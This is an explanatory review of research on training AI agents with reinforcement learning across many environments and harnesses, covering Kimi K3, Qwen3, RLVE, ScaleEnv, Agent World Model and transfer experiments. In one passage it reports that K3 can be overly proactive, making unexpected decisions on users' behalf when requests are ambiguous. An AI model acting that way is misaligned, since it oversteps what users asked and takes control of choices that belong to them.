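Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger model, in July 2026. According to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks enabled "compositional generalization and robust long-horizon execution". Compositional generalisation is the ability to combine skills in ways that training did not cover.

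According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter analysis of the technical report, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of the three domains and three levels of reasoning effort. No single run covered all of K3's tasks. Moonshot then distilled the nine models into one, much as DeepSeek did for V4, using the teacher that matched each task's domain and effort level. If K3 can combine coding with general office work, it must have learned to do so either during distillation or in training before the reinforcement learning.

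Moonshot also varied the harness. Its training software can assemble a harness from modules for tools, system prompts, context management, memory and sub-agents, and can imitate Kimi Code, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes. codepointer reports that different groups of tasks used different configurations. This exposes the model to more harnesses, but running each task in several harnesses would better teach it that the harness doesn't change the task. If web design always came with one harness and software repair with another, a model could learn separate habits for each pair and still earn full reward.

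Training and evaluation used 51,219,741 sandboxes, built from 1,505,678 images, or about 34 sandboxes per image. A sandbox is a temporary computer in which an agent works, and an image is a saved copy of the files and software it starts with. These counts are weak evidence of breadth because, as with DeepSeek's code-repair set-ups, many of the images may differ in content but not in rules.

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), is more useful on robustness because it describes weaknesses in the model. During training, K3 always had access to its earlier reasoning. If a harness fails to pass this reasoning back, or a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session, the quality of its output "may become highly unstable". This is a real example of a feature that never varied in training, like the currency in the travel example. Moonshot varied the tools, prompts and context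 management, but this did not prepare K3 to work without its earlier reasoning.

K3's other weakness is that it can be too proactive, making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot AI attributes this to the emphasis on long, difficult tasks in training and advises developers to set explicit limits in the prompt. Such tasks reward an agent for continuing to work, but occasionally it should stop and ask the user. Training on more of them could make the problem worse.

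K3's scores also show why a model's lowest score should be compared with other models' scores. K3's lowest score in Moonshot's table is 23.0%, on a set of very hard visual puzzles called ZeroBench, but no other model in the comparison beat it. K3 is furthest behind the best competitor on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where it scored 43.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3%. If the best competing score is a fair estimate of what is attainable, K3's regret, or shortfall from the attainable score, is largest on that exam's expert-level questions.

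### How much does K3 depend on its harness?

On DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent. This suggests that it handles a change of harness well, at least between those two. For most other benchmarks, Moonshot reports a score from only one harness. It used Kimi Code for Terminal-Bench and Claude Code for SWE Marathon, and doesn't explain the choice in the post.

Composio's *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026* (2026) tested K3 in eight harnesses on the same 25 tasks. K3 completed the most tasks in Oh My Pi (22), followed by Kimi Code (21), and the fewest in Codex (17). The test is small, and Composio sells tools for agents.

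Chance could account for much of this seemingly large effect. K3 passed the same 12 tasks and failed the same three in all eight harnesses, so the differences come from the other ten. If K3 had a 50% chance of passing each of those ten in every harness, the best and worst of the eight scores would still typically differ by four or five tasks. Repeated runs would separate the effect of the harness from K3's variation between runs.

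Still, K3 passed 12 tasks (48%) in all eight harnesses, and a user who needs it to work in any customer's harness can count on only those. Its pass rate in the best single harness was 88%. An average of the eight pass rates would show neither figure.

### Do different tasks help or hurt each other?

Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) gives some of the clearest evidence that wider training can have drawbacks. Qwen3's first stage of reinforcement learning used GRPO on just 3,995 reasoning problems, which the team chose to be as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The team then fine-tuned the model to answer either with or without extended reasoning. A later stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 general tasks, including instruction following, writing and tool use.

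The report tracks a 32-billion-parameter model through these stages. The scores below are with extended reasoning on.

| Test | After reasoning stage | After fine-tuning | After general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, internal test | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard, general requests | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, maths | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

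The average of the four scores rose by six points, while maths and programming each fell by more than two. The Qwen team suggests that training on a broader range of general tasks may have weakened the model's specialised abilities, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. An average-case objective permits this trade, even though a user who mainly writes difficult programs would have been better off with the earlier version.

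In its report on Nemotron 3 Nano (2025), NVIDIA says that training on all environments at once gave stable gains across benchmarks, whereas training on a single environment often damaged other abilities beyond recovery. It therefore mixed maths, programming, instruction following, tool use and other tasks in the same stage, and moved from easier tasks to harder ones.

The two findings are compatible, since in both cases the model lost some of an ability while training concentrated on something else. NVIDIA's remedy is to keep every ability in the training mixture from start to finish, which is a good argument for mixing kinds of task. But that argument is about using many environments instead of one, and it gives no reason to expect a thousand coding environments to protect a model better than a hundred.

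Other developers train abilities separately and combine them later. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, one each for software engineering, web development, command-line work, web search and general tasks. Kuaishou then distils them into one model. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes the same process with four specialists, one of which was trained to work in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode.

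Since distillation covers all the domains together, these developers may get much of the protection that NVIDIA describes. But their way of combining specialists can give little weight to rare, serious errors. In *IQuest-Q1*, the student's training signal for each token is

$$\tilde a = \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{q}{p},\, -c,\, c\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability the teacher gives that token, $p$ is the student's probability, and $c$ is a fixed limit. With $c = 2$, for example, a token that the teacher considers a thousand times less likely than the student does counts no more than one it considers about seven times less likely. The loss also divides each rollout's total by its length. A single disastrous command therefore carries a hundredth of the weight in a rollout that is a hundred times as long. These choices limit how far a few extreme tokens or very long rollouts can push an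 update, but a worst-case method would do the opposite and concentrate on the largest errors.

The choice of teacher also matters. IQuest-Q1 assigns each task to one teacher by domain, so the student learns from the multi-harness specialist only on that specialist's tasks. The student must then generalize the flexibility it learns there to long coding or security tasks on its own.

### Why the reports can't isolate breadth

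Alibaba's statement about Qwen3.5 (February 2026) is typical of how developers argue for more environments. The company attributed most of the post-training gains over Qwen3 to scaling up reinforcement-learning tasks and environments, and illustrated the effect with each model's average rank on several agent benchmarks. An average rank shows even less about a model's weak points than an average score does, because a drop from second place to third counts the same whether the model lost one point or thirty.

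Some of the growth in training material is also what Zhang and colleagues call task scaling. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, another 2026 release, Alibaba built large numbers of checkable coding tasks, many from GitHub, and paired them with software in which the model could run its code.

Comparing the scores of successive models can't show whether broader training makes agents robust, because the models differ in too many other ways. Between K2 and K3, Moonshot increased the parameters from 1.04 trillion to 2.8 trillion, replaced most of the attention mechanism, and changed the data, the reinforcement learning and the harnesses. K3 would probably have been a better agent than K2 even if it had been trained on K2's tasks. The controlled comparison missing from DeepSeek's ablation is also missing here, perhaps because each run is expensive and the company would release only one of the resulting models.

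Developers also choose which tests to publish and how to run them. Suppose a model performs equally well in three harnesses, and chance variation in each score has a standard deviation of two points. A developer who runs all three and publishes the best score will overstate the model's performance by about 1.7 points on average. Moonshot's visual training raised text scores by about two points, so even set-up choices made in good faith can change scores by about as much as the training does.

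*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) points out another problem, which is that the usual evidence for a training run is a higher score on a benchmark whose format matches the training data. For a stricter test, the researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning alone, on 1,700 coding tasks that experts had built in two formats, and compared the model before and after on six outside benchmarks. Four of these came out after the researchers had collected their training data, and one involves building software for hours, far longer than any task in training.

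That design rules out several explanations that developers' reports leave open, because the starting model is fixed and the tests are independent. But it doesn't show whether 1,700 tasks in two formats are better than 1,700 tasks in one. Testing that would require training both ways. With *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues at Prime Intellect have made such work easier for outsiders by releasing a 106-billion-parameter model trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, together with the infrastructure they used to train it.

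The table compares the reports that say most about training on a mixture.

| Report | What varied | How tasks were weighted | Objective | Evidence of transfer | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Tools, simulated users, subjects | More from neglected subjects; only moderate difficulty in maths, science and logic | Average reward | Even scores across customer-service categories, in a familiar format | Airlines, 56.5 |
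| *Kimi K2.5* | Text and images, grouped by ability | Shares not stated | Average reward | Text scores up about 2 points after visual training | Image questions, 21.3% against 31.5% for text |
| *Kimi K3* | Domains, reasoning effort, harnesses | One teacher per domain and effort level | Reward for each teacher, then distillation | DeepSWE scores within 0.2 points in two harnesses | Unstable without its earlier reasoning |
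| Qwen3 | Reasoning, then over 20 general tasks | Hard but learnable reasoning problems | Average reward | Tool use up 15 points in the general stage | Maths and programming fell |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Several kinds of environment at once | Easier tasks first, then harder | Average reward | Stable gains from joint training | Lasting damage to other abilities after single-environment training |

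## Experiments that increase the number of training environments

DeepSeek's ablation for V3.2 changed the kind of environment the model trained in, but not the number. A few research groups have varied the number, mostly with small models, which take less compute to train several times. Training in more environments generally raised average scores in unfamiliar environments. Adding environments helped most when the model started with only a few, and poorly built environments helped much less.

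### RLVE: from one environment to 256

RLVE is the cleanest of these experiments. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. The model has no tools and answers in one reply, so the environments differ in their problems and verifiers but little in how the model acts.

In one environment, the model must find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The generator guarantees that a solution exists by connecting the points in a random order, and then adds other connections. The verifier only has to check each step of the model's route. Problems at level 0 have three points, and each level adds one more.

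Every environment starts at level 0. RLVE counts the model's attempts at the highest open level in each environment and, after at least 128 attempts, checks whether at least 90% were correct. If so, it opens the next level. It resets the count in either case. RLVE draws new problems at random from the four highest open levels, so the easiest levels drop out as the model improves. For example, a model that has reached level 6 in the route environment trains on networks of six to nine points.

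To test the effect of breadth, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 randomly chosen environments and generated 50 problems from each. They formed nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 training environments from the rest. The smallest set contains only multiplication, the set of four adds division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 adds problems such as finding shortest paths. They trained four models on each set with the same settings: Qwen2.5-7B-Base and three reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, two of which had already been through reinforcement learning. All four models were consistently more accurate in the held-out environments when trained on larger sets, although the paper plots the gains without listing their size.

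Adding environments usually also adds problems, and either could explain a higher score. RLVE separates the two effects because its multiplication environment alone can generate as many new problems as training can use, and the 90% rule keeps making them harder. The model trained only on multiplication still did worse in the held-out environments than a model trained on more environments. However, RLVE tested only one set of environments of each size, so another single environment might have transferred better than multiplication.

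The training and held-out environments also come from the same suite. The held-out CountdownClose, DoubleStackSorting and SkyscraperPuzzle closely resemble CountdownEqual, SingleStackSorting and SkyscraperSumPuzzle, which are in the set of 256 training environments but not in the set of 16. Some of the gain from 16 to 256 may therefore come from practice on near-copies of the test problems, which would not help in an environment unlike any in training.

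Zeng and colleagues report only average accuracy over the 50 held-out environments, so accuracy could have fallen in a few of them while the average rose. Even success in all 50 would be compatible with failure in about 6% of similar environments, by the rule of three. After 400 steps of training on all 256 training environments, the highest open difficulty level ranged from 0 to 12, so in at least one environment a model had still not reached 90% on the easiest problems.

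### The run on all 400 environments

Zeng and colleagues also trained on the whole suite, starting from ProRL-1.5B-v2. This model had already been trained with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems, and had almost stopped improving. About 1,100 further GPU-hours with RLVE raised its average over six maths, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, whereas continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

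This is good evidence that practice on artificial puzzles carries over to established benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the number of environments matters, because the original training data already covered maths, programming, logic, science and instruction following. The model may have benefited mainly from new problems at a suitable level of difficulty.

A second comparison started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model that had not had any reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training with RLVE beat training on DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 maths problems, by about two points on the same six benchmarks. RLVE did better on programming, logic and most of the maths, but about equally well on the AIME competitions. Its lead outside maths is unsurprising, since DeepMath-103K contains only maths.

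### Do the returns diminish?

Agents that use tools need more elaborate environments, and the evidence of diminishing returns for these agents is fairly direct. *ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build 16 domains, such as job seeking and pet care, each with 20 to 80 tools and its own database structure. A program scores each rollout by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

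They trained Qwen3-8B on different numbers of domains and tasks, then tested it on VitaBench, which simulates deliveries, in-store services, travel bookings and requests that combine these. The table gives the average success rate over the four categories. Before this training, the model scored 9.8%.

| Training domains | 16 tasks per domain | 32 tasks per domain | 64 tasks per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
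| 4 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| 8 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 14.5 |

Going from four to eight domains adds between 1.6 and 3.6 points, but going from eight to 16 adds at most 0.5. Three runs of the full training with different random seeds ranged from 15.0 to 16.1, so a difference of half a point could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is fairer when the total number of tasks is the same. For 256 tasks, the score was 12.1 with four domains, 14.1 with eight and 13.9 with 16. Spreading the same number of tasks over more domains therefore helped up to eight domains and made no clear difference after that.

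Training on more tasks can also partly make up for having fewer domains. In another test, Tu and colleagues trained on 1,024 tasks from four domains, using two different sets of domains. The resulting models scored 13.8 and 13.3, compared with 14.5 for training on the same number of tasks from 16 domains. They call the two sets non-overlapping, but both include job seeking.

They nevertheless conclude that performance had not fully levelled off at 16 domains, because in a separate experiment that kept the number of tasks at 1,024, scores on both VitaBench and τ²-bench rose steadily from two domains to 16. That experiment measured pass@4, so the last few domains may have helped the model find a solution occasionally without making it much more reliable.

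Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, increased the number of environments much further. Their system, Agent World Model, generated 1,000 environments with ten tasks each, at about $57 per hundred environments. A language model starts from a scenario such as an online shop, writes tasks that users might want done, then writes a database, tools and checking code to support them. To save compute, the researchers trained on 526 environments with 3,315 tasks.

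In the scaling experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters got much worse after training on ten environments, improved substantially with 100 and improved further with 526. Unlike RLVE, this experiment does not separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more tasks. Ten environments contain at most 100 tasks. If the run was as long as the main one, with 96 steps of 64 tasks, the model saw each task about 60 times, compared with about twice in the full run. The poor result could therefore come from memorising a small set of tasks, regardless of how many environments they came from.

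*Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection, CodeGym, which is made from programming problems. In one of its environments, the model must find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it cannot see. One function returns the length of the list and the target, another returns the number at a given position, and a third submits the answer. To confirm that an environment is solvable, a language model writes up to ten programs that use only that environment's functions, and at least one must pass every test.

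Du and colleagues then kept only the tasks that take 10 to 256 tool calls and that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved at most once in four attempts. A working program shows that each task is possible, so they could keep tasks that the model never solved, which DeepSeek's filter would have removed. Their filter left more than 80,000 tasks in 13,000 environments. Training on these tasks raised the model's accuracy on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, by 8.7 points.

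The 8.7-point gain is an impressive transfer from programming puzzles to customer service, but it compares the model before and after training, so it doesn't show whether 13,000 environments are better than 1,000. CodeGym's environments also share a template in which the model observes the problem, calls functions and submits one answer, so the rules probably vary less than the number of environments suggests.

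### Whether the environments work

Tu and colleagues tested how much the quality of the environments matters by leaving out the step that runs each task's tools and repairs the database when they fail. Without this step, a task might require refunding an order that doesn't exist. Training on the unchecked tasks raised Qwen3-8B's average over the three τ²-bench categories from 30.1 to 32.5, while training on the checked tasks raised it to 38.5, so checking accounted for most of the gain.

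The verifier had an equally large effect in Agent World Model. The table shows how three sizes of Qwen3 scored on BFCLv3, a test of calling functions correctly.

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| A language model judges the rollout alone | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Code checks the database | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| A language model judges with the code's findings | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

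Training with the weakest verifier made the smallest model worse. The code-only verifier raised that model's score by less than one point, and the combined verifier raised it by nearly ten. Wang and colleagues attribute the code-only verifier's failures to imperfections in the environments, which can make correct work look wrong. The combined verifier allows for these imperfections.

They also kept the tasks and tools but had GPT-5 simulate the tools' responses instead of running real code. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below its score before training. A simulated booking system may have no record of a booking it has just confirmed, and a correct action then gives the model a misleading training signal.

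Agent World Model can also be compared, more roughly, with *EnvScaler* (2026), a rival collection of 191 environments. In a sample of 100 environments from each collection, GPT-5.1 classified 57% of EnvScaler's tasks as blocked by faults, compared with 14% of Agent World Model's. Training on a similar number of Agent World Model environments gave better results on BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe. But on τ²-bench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with EnvScaler scored 39.4, compared with 33.5 for one trained on Agent World Model's 526 environments. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler builds its environments from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-bench. If so, a smaller number of environments close to the intended use helped more than a larger number of general ones.

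The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Zeng and colleagues repeated their training on 256 environments with problems drawn evenly from levels 0 to 20, which covers every level the models had reached under the 90% rule. All four models did worse than they had under that rule with the same environments. The team wrote all 400 of its environments by hand because, when it tried having language models build them, it found it hard to keep the problems unambiguous and the verifiers reliable.

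In these experiments, faulty environments or verifiers hurt the models' performance more than moderately reducing the number of environments. Quality and number are connected, though, because a faulty environment adds to the count without adding much useful practice. None of the groups compared a small, carefully built collection with a large, carelessly built one at equal cost, which is the choice a developer would face.

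### Which tasks gain

The category scores are more encouraging than the average about environments where models do poorly. Telecoms was the lowest-scoring τ²-bench category, both before and after training, for all five Qwen3 models that Tu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained, but its score rose for every model, by 3.7 to 7.0 points. For the 14-billion-parameter model in Agent World Model, it rose by 5.5 points, while the overall score rose by 2.3. These comparisons are with untrained models, so they show the benefit of the training as a whole, not of its breadth in particular.

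Scores in other categories stayed flat or fell. Training with ScaleEnv did not improve Qwen3-32B's score on airline requests. In Agent World Model, the smallest model's airline score fell from 21.0 to 19.0, even though its overall score rose from 15.8 to 22.6.

On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose by 12 points, but its score for resisting hallucination, which includes recognising when no tool is suitable, fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues think their reward for correctly formatted tool calls caused the drop, because it always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. All 526 environments used this reward, so adding more of them would not have corrected the problem. The other two models' scores in this category barely changed.

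The same model also improved less on harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues divided BFCLv3 by the number of tool calls required, it gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. On τ²-bench the gains were more even, at 9.3, 6.2 and 4.5 points. This may be partly because the model never solved 23.7% of its training tasks during the run and so learned little from them.

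*ToolSpace* (2026) reports similarly uneven gains from imitation learning. Its developers fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples from different fractions of their environments, ranging from one-sixteenth to all of them. As the number of environments grew, scores on a banking test improved more slowly than scores on other tests. They attribute this to the banking test's reliance on a narrower set of tools. Training on a wide variety of environments seems to be an inefficient way to prepare a model for one specialised system.

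### Reshaping environments around a model's weaknesses

A developer who knows where an agent fails could train it to overcome those failures instead of adding environments at random. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by altering existing environments. For example, if an agent in a simulated house must put a clean mug on a desk, EnvHarness can hide the mug in a closed drawer, shorten the description of the room so that the agent has to explore, or add a second task, such as heating a potato.

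A language model called EnvRigger chooses the first two kinds of change automatically:

1. It runs the agent on a task several times and looks for a cause of failure, such as repeating the same action or misreading a long result.
2. It writes a change that makes the agent practise the missing skill. If the agent keeps failing, the change makes the task easier, and if the agent always succeeds, it makes the task harder.
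3. It runs the agent again in the altered environment and revises or rejects the change if the task has become impossible or too easy.

The original verifier still decides whether the agent succeeded, so the method avoids the unreliable new verifiers that limit many synthetic environments.

In most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged. They extracted written advice from the model's practice attempts and gave it to the model during the test. Without advice, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.7% of held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified. Advice from 300 reshaped environments raised this to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for 300 original environments and 50.4% for 300 generated by a separate program. As the number of environments grew, scores levelled off for the original and generated environments but were still rising for the reshaped ones. However, the reshaped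 environments' lead over the original ones was only 2.7 points, and repeated runs on this benchmark had standard deviations of about two to three points.

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. In ALFWorld, the simulated house, reshaped environments raised success on familiar types of task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar types fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. That drop would be one game in ALFWorld's standard set of 134 unfamiliar games. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. Targeted practice did improve transfer in ALFWorld when it took the form of written advice. Compared with advice from the original environments, advice from reshaped ones raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success on unfamiliar types of task from 61.4% to 70.4%, but on familiar types only from 63.3% to 66.2%.

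EnvRigger still falls short of a worst-case objective because it looks for weaknesses one task at a time and does not give more training to the environment where the agent does worst. *EnvSched* (2026) describes another system, Agent-World, that comes closer by finding gaps in an agent's abilities across many environments and generating tasks to fill them.

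## Experiments that train in some environments and test in others

Other researchers train a model in only one or two environments and report its score in each of the others. Scores rise a lot in the training environments and change much less in the others, where some fall.

### One environment at a time

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* uses five environments. The model shops online in WebShop, does household chores in ALFWorld, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft and moves through a simple grid world in BabyAI. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO, and averaged scores over eight attempts at each test task. The table shows the larger model's scores, with the mean and the lowest of the five.

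| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | 37.4 | 26.6 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | 52.8 | 24.1 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | 45.1 | 16.8 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | 52.2 | 31.5 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | 53.0 | 29.6 |
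| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | 39.2 | 10.3 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in each of the others. Training in ALFWorld raised the model's ALFWorld score by 65.4 points. Training in BabyAI lowered its scores in the other environments by 3.2 points on average, and its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The mean score rose in all five runs, but the lowest score fell in three.

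Training transferred much better to new problems in a familiar environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

Better search queries plausibly explain some of the transfer. The untrained model tends to paste a shopper's whole request into WebShop's search box. After training in SearchQA, it writes better queries, and its WebShop score rises by 18.5 points. BabyAI, by contrast, lists the valid actions at every step, and the researchers think the model trained there came to rely on that list, which the other environments don't provide.

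The smaller model's results complicate this explanation. After the same BabyAI training, its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. A habit of relying on the list should have hurt it in WebShop too. Each combination of model and environment has only one reported result, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the contrast.

### Adding a second environment

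The researchers then trained the larger model in one environment followed by another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. It usually kept most of what it had learned first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.3 in WebShop, almost the same as before the second stage, and 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than after TextCraft training alone. But training in SearchQA cut an earlier TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6, and a model that had already trained in ALFWorld reached only 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 after BabyAI training alone.

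In all 20 runs, the mean score over the five environments was higher than the untrained model's. But in 12 of them the lowest score was below the untrained model's lowest, 26.6, though in three of those 12 it was below by about a point or less. The table shows five of the runs.

| Training order | Mean | Lowest | Environment with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, then ALFWorld | 66.2 | 34.2 | SearchQA |
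| ALFWorld, then SearchQA | 61.9 | 43.5 | TextCraft |
| TextCraft, then WebShop | 58.5 | 18.3 | ALFWorld |
| BabyAI, then ALFWorld | 53.3 | 13.6 | WebShop |
| SearchQA, then BabyAI | 43.7 | 14.1 | ALFWorld |

The first row has the highest mean of all 20 runs, and the second has the highest minimum.

The model's lowest score depended more on which environments it trained in than on whether it trained in a second one. ALFWorld was the untrained model's weakest environment. Of the eight runs that included it, six raised the lowest score, and both of the others included BabyAI. Of the 12 runs without ALFWorld, only two raised the lowest score, one of them by less than a tenth of a point. In most cases, then, the model had to train in its weakest environment, because training elsewhere did not help enough there.

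The order of training also affected the scores. After training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, the model scored 40.6 in TextCraft and 24.1 in ALFWorld, neither of which it had trained in. With the order reversed, it scored 25.0 and 14.1. The researchers suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one works as a curriculum.

Finally, they trained one model on a random mixture of all five environments and others on all five in sequence. Both approaches did well overall, with somewhat more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA during the long sequences. The paper plots the mixture's scores but doesn't list them. Every test environment was also used in training, so the result supports joint training as a way to keep several skills but doesn't show how the models would perform in a new environment.

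### When every other score falls

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that performance fell in every environment outside training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from that environment and on its own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained the model with 150 steps of reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the other three, using three random seeds for each experiment.

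| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 | 14.1 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 33.2 | 9.8 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 26.7 | 9.0 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | 29.2 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | 26.5 | 12.0 |

On average, the model gained 36 points in its training environment and lost 4.4 in each of the others. In every run, the mean score over the four environments rose but the lowest score fell.

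Part of the difference from the Qwen experiments may come from the fine-tuning. Three of the four environments were already familiar to the model, so it had more to forget. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with only 20 initial steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, most of the model's other scores still fell.

The starting model that had gone through the demonstration stage, a broad fine-tuning, kept more of its performance in environments the fine-tuning data covered but lost more in Sokoban, which the data left out. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without the demonstration stage, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score stayed at about 12.5 without the demonstration stage but dropped from 14.1 to 9.0 with it.

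Reasoning sometimes mattered even more. After ALFWorld training, the fine-tuned model scored 30.5 in WebShop if it reasoned step by step during both training and testing, and 1.0 if it did not.

### What four environments can show

By Liu and colleagues' ranking, training in SciWorld did the least damage elsewhere, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. They connect this ranking to two properties of the environments:

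- State information richness is how much the model has to read at each step. They measure it by the average number of characters in a state, which is 1,572 in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the others.
- Planning complexity is how long a sequence of actions the task demands. They measure it by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps. It is 33.9 in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others.

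SciWorld and Sokoban rank fairly high on both richness and planning complexity, while ALFWorld and WebShop each rank low on one. But with only four environments, this pattern could easily arise by chance. The rank correlation with generalisation is 0.4 for richness and 0.6 for planning complexity. If the rankings were unrelated, correlations at least that high would occur 38% and 21% of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues also chose the two properties after seeing the results, and they describe the evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

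How much the model improved in its training environment fits the ranking better, with a correlation of 0.8 between smaller gains there and better generalisation. To test this explanation, the researchers doubled the length of Sokoban training, which raised the fine-tuned model's gain there to 68.4 points, more than the 60.6 it had gained in ALFWorld. Sokoban training still led to a higher WebShop score than ALFWorld training (36.9 against 30.5), but the SciWorld score was now slightly lower (9.7 against 10.0).

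That weakens one of the study's most striking claims, that training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, generalises to laboratory work in SciWorld better than training on the realistic household chores in ALFWorld. Even before the extra training, Sokoban lowered the SciWorld score, though by less than ALFWorld did. The score fell from 18.0 to 13.0 after Sokoban training and to 10.0 after ALFWorld training. WebShop training reduced it least, to 13.8.

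### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues then changed one of the two properties directly. They added irrelevant text to about half of the training rollouts and kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. A model looking for an apple to slice might also read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor in the room was showing a shopping page. The table gives the average score over the environments the model had not trained in.

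| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With demonstrations | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| With demonstrations | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| With demonstrations | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| Without demonstrations | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Without demonstrations | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
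| Without demonstrations | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |

The extra text reduced the loss in all six cases but never eliminated it. It lowered scores in the training environment by at most four points. The paper reports relative improvements of 33% to 43% for the model without demonstrations, but applying its formula to its scores gives 20% to 30%.

Some individual scores again fell, which the averages don't show. Of the 15 scores behind the table, 11 rose, one stayed the same and three fell. For the model trained in ALFWorld without demonstrations, the extra text raised the WebShop score from 15.2 to 23.8 but lowered the Sokoban score from 14.0 to 11.2.

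This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the text changed. It supports adding distractions to an existing environment, which is easy to do. It doesn't show that environments with more *useful* information are better for training, since the model may have learned only to ignore irrelevant details.

### Environments that interfere with one another

Training in one environment can lower performance in another. This negative transfer can also occur when a model trains on several environments together. NVIDIA found joint training stable for Nemotron 3 Nano, and *RISED* (2026) cites several studies in which jointly trained models could match specialists that each trained in one environment. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests when jointly trained models fail to match the specialists.

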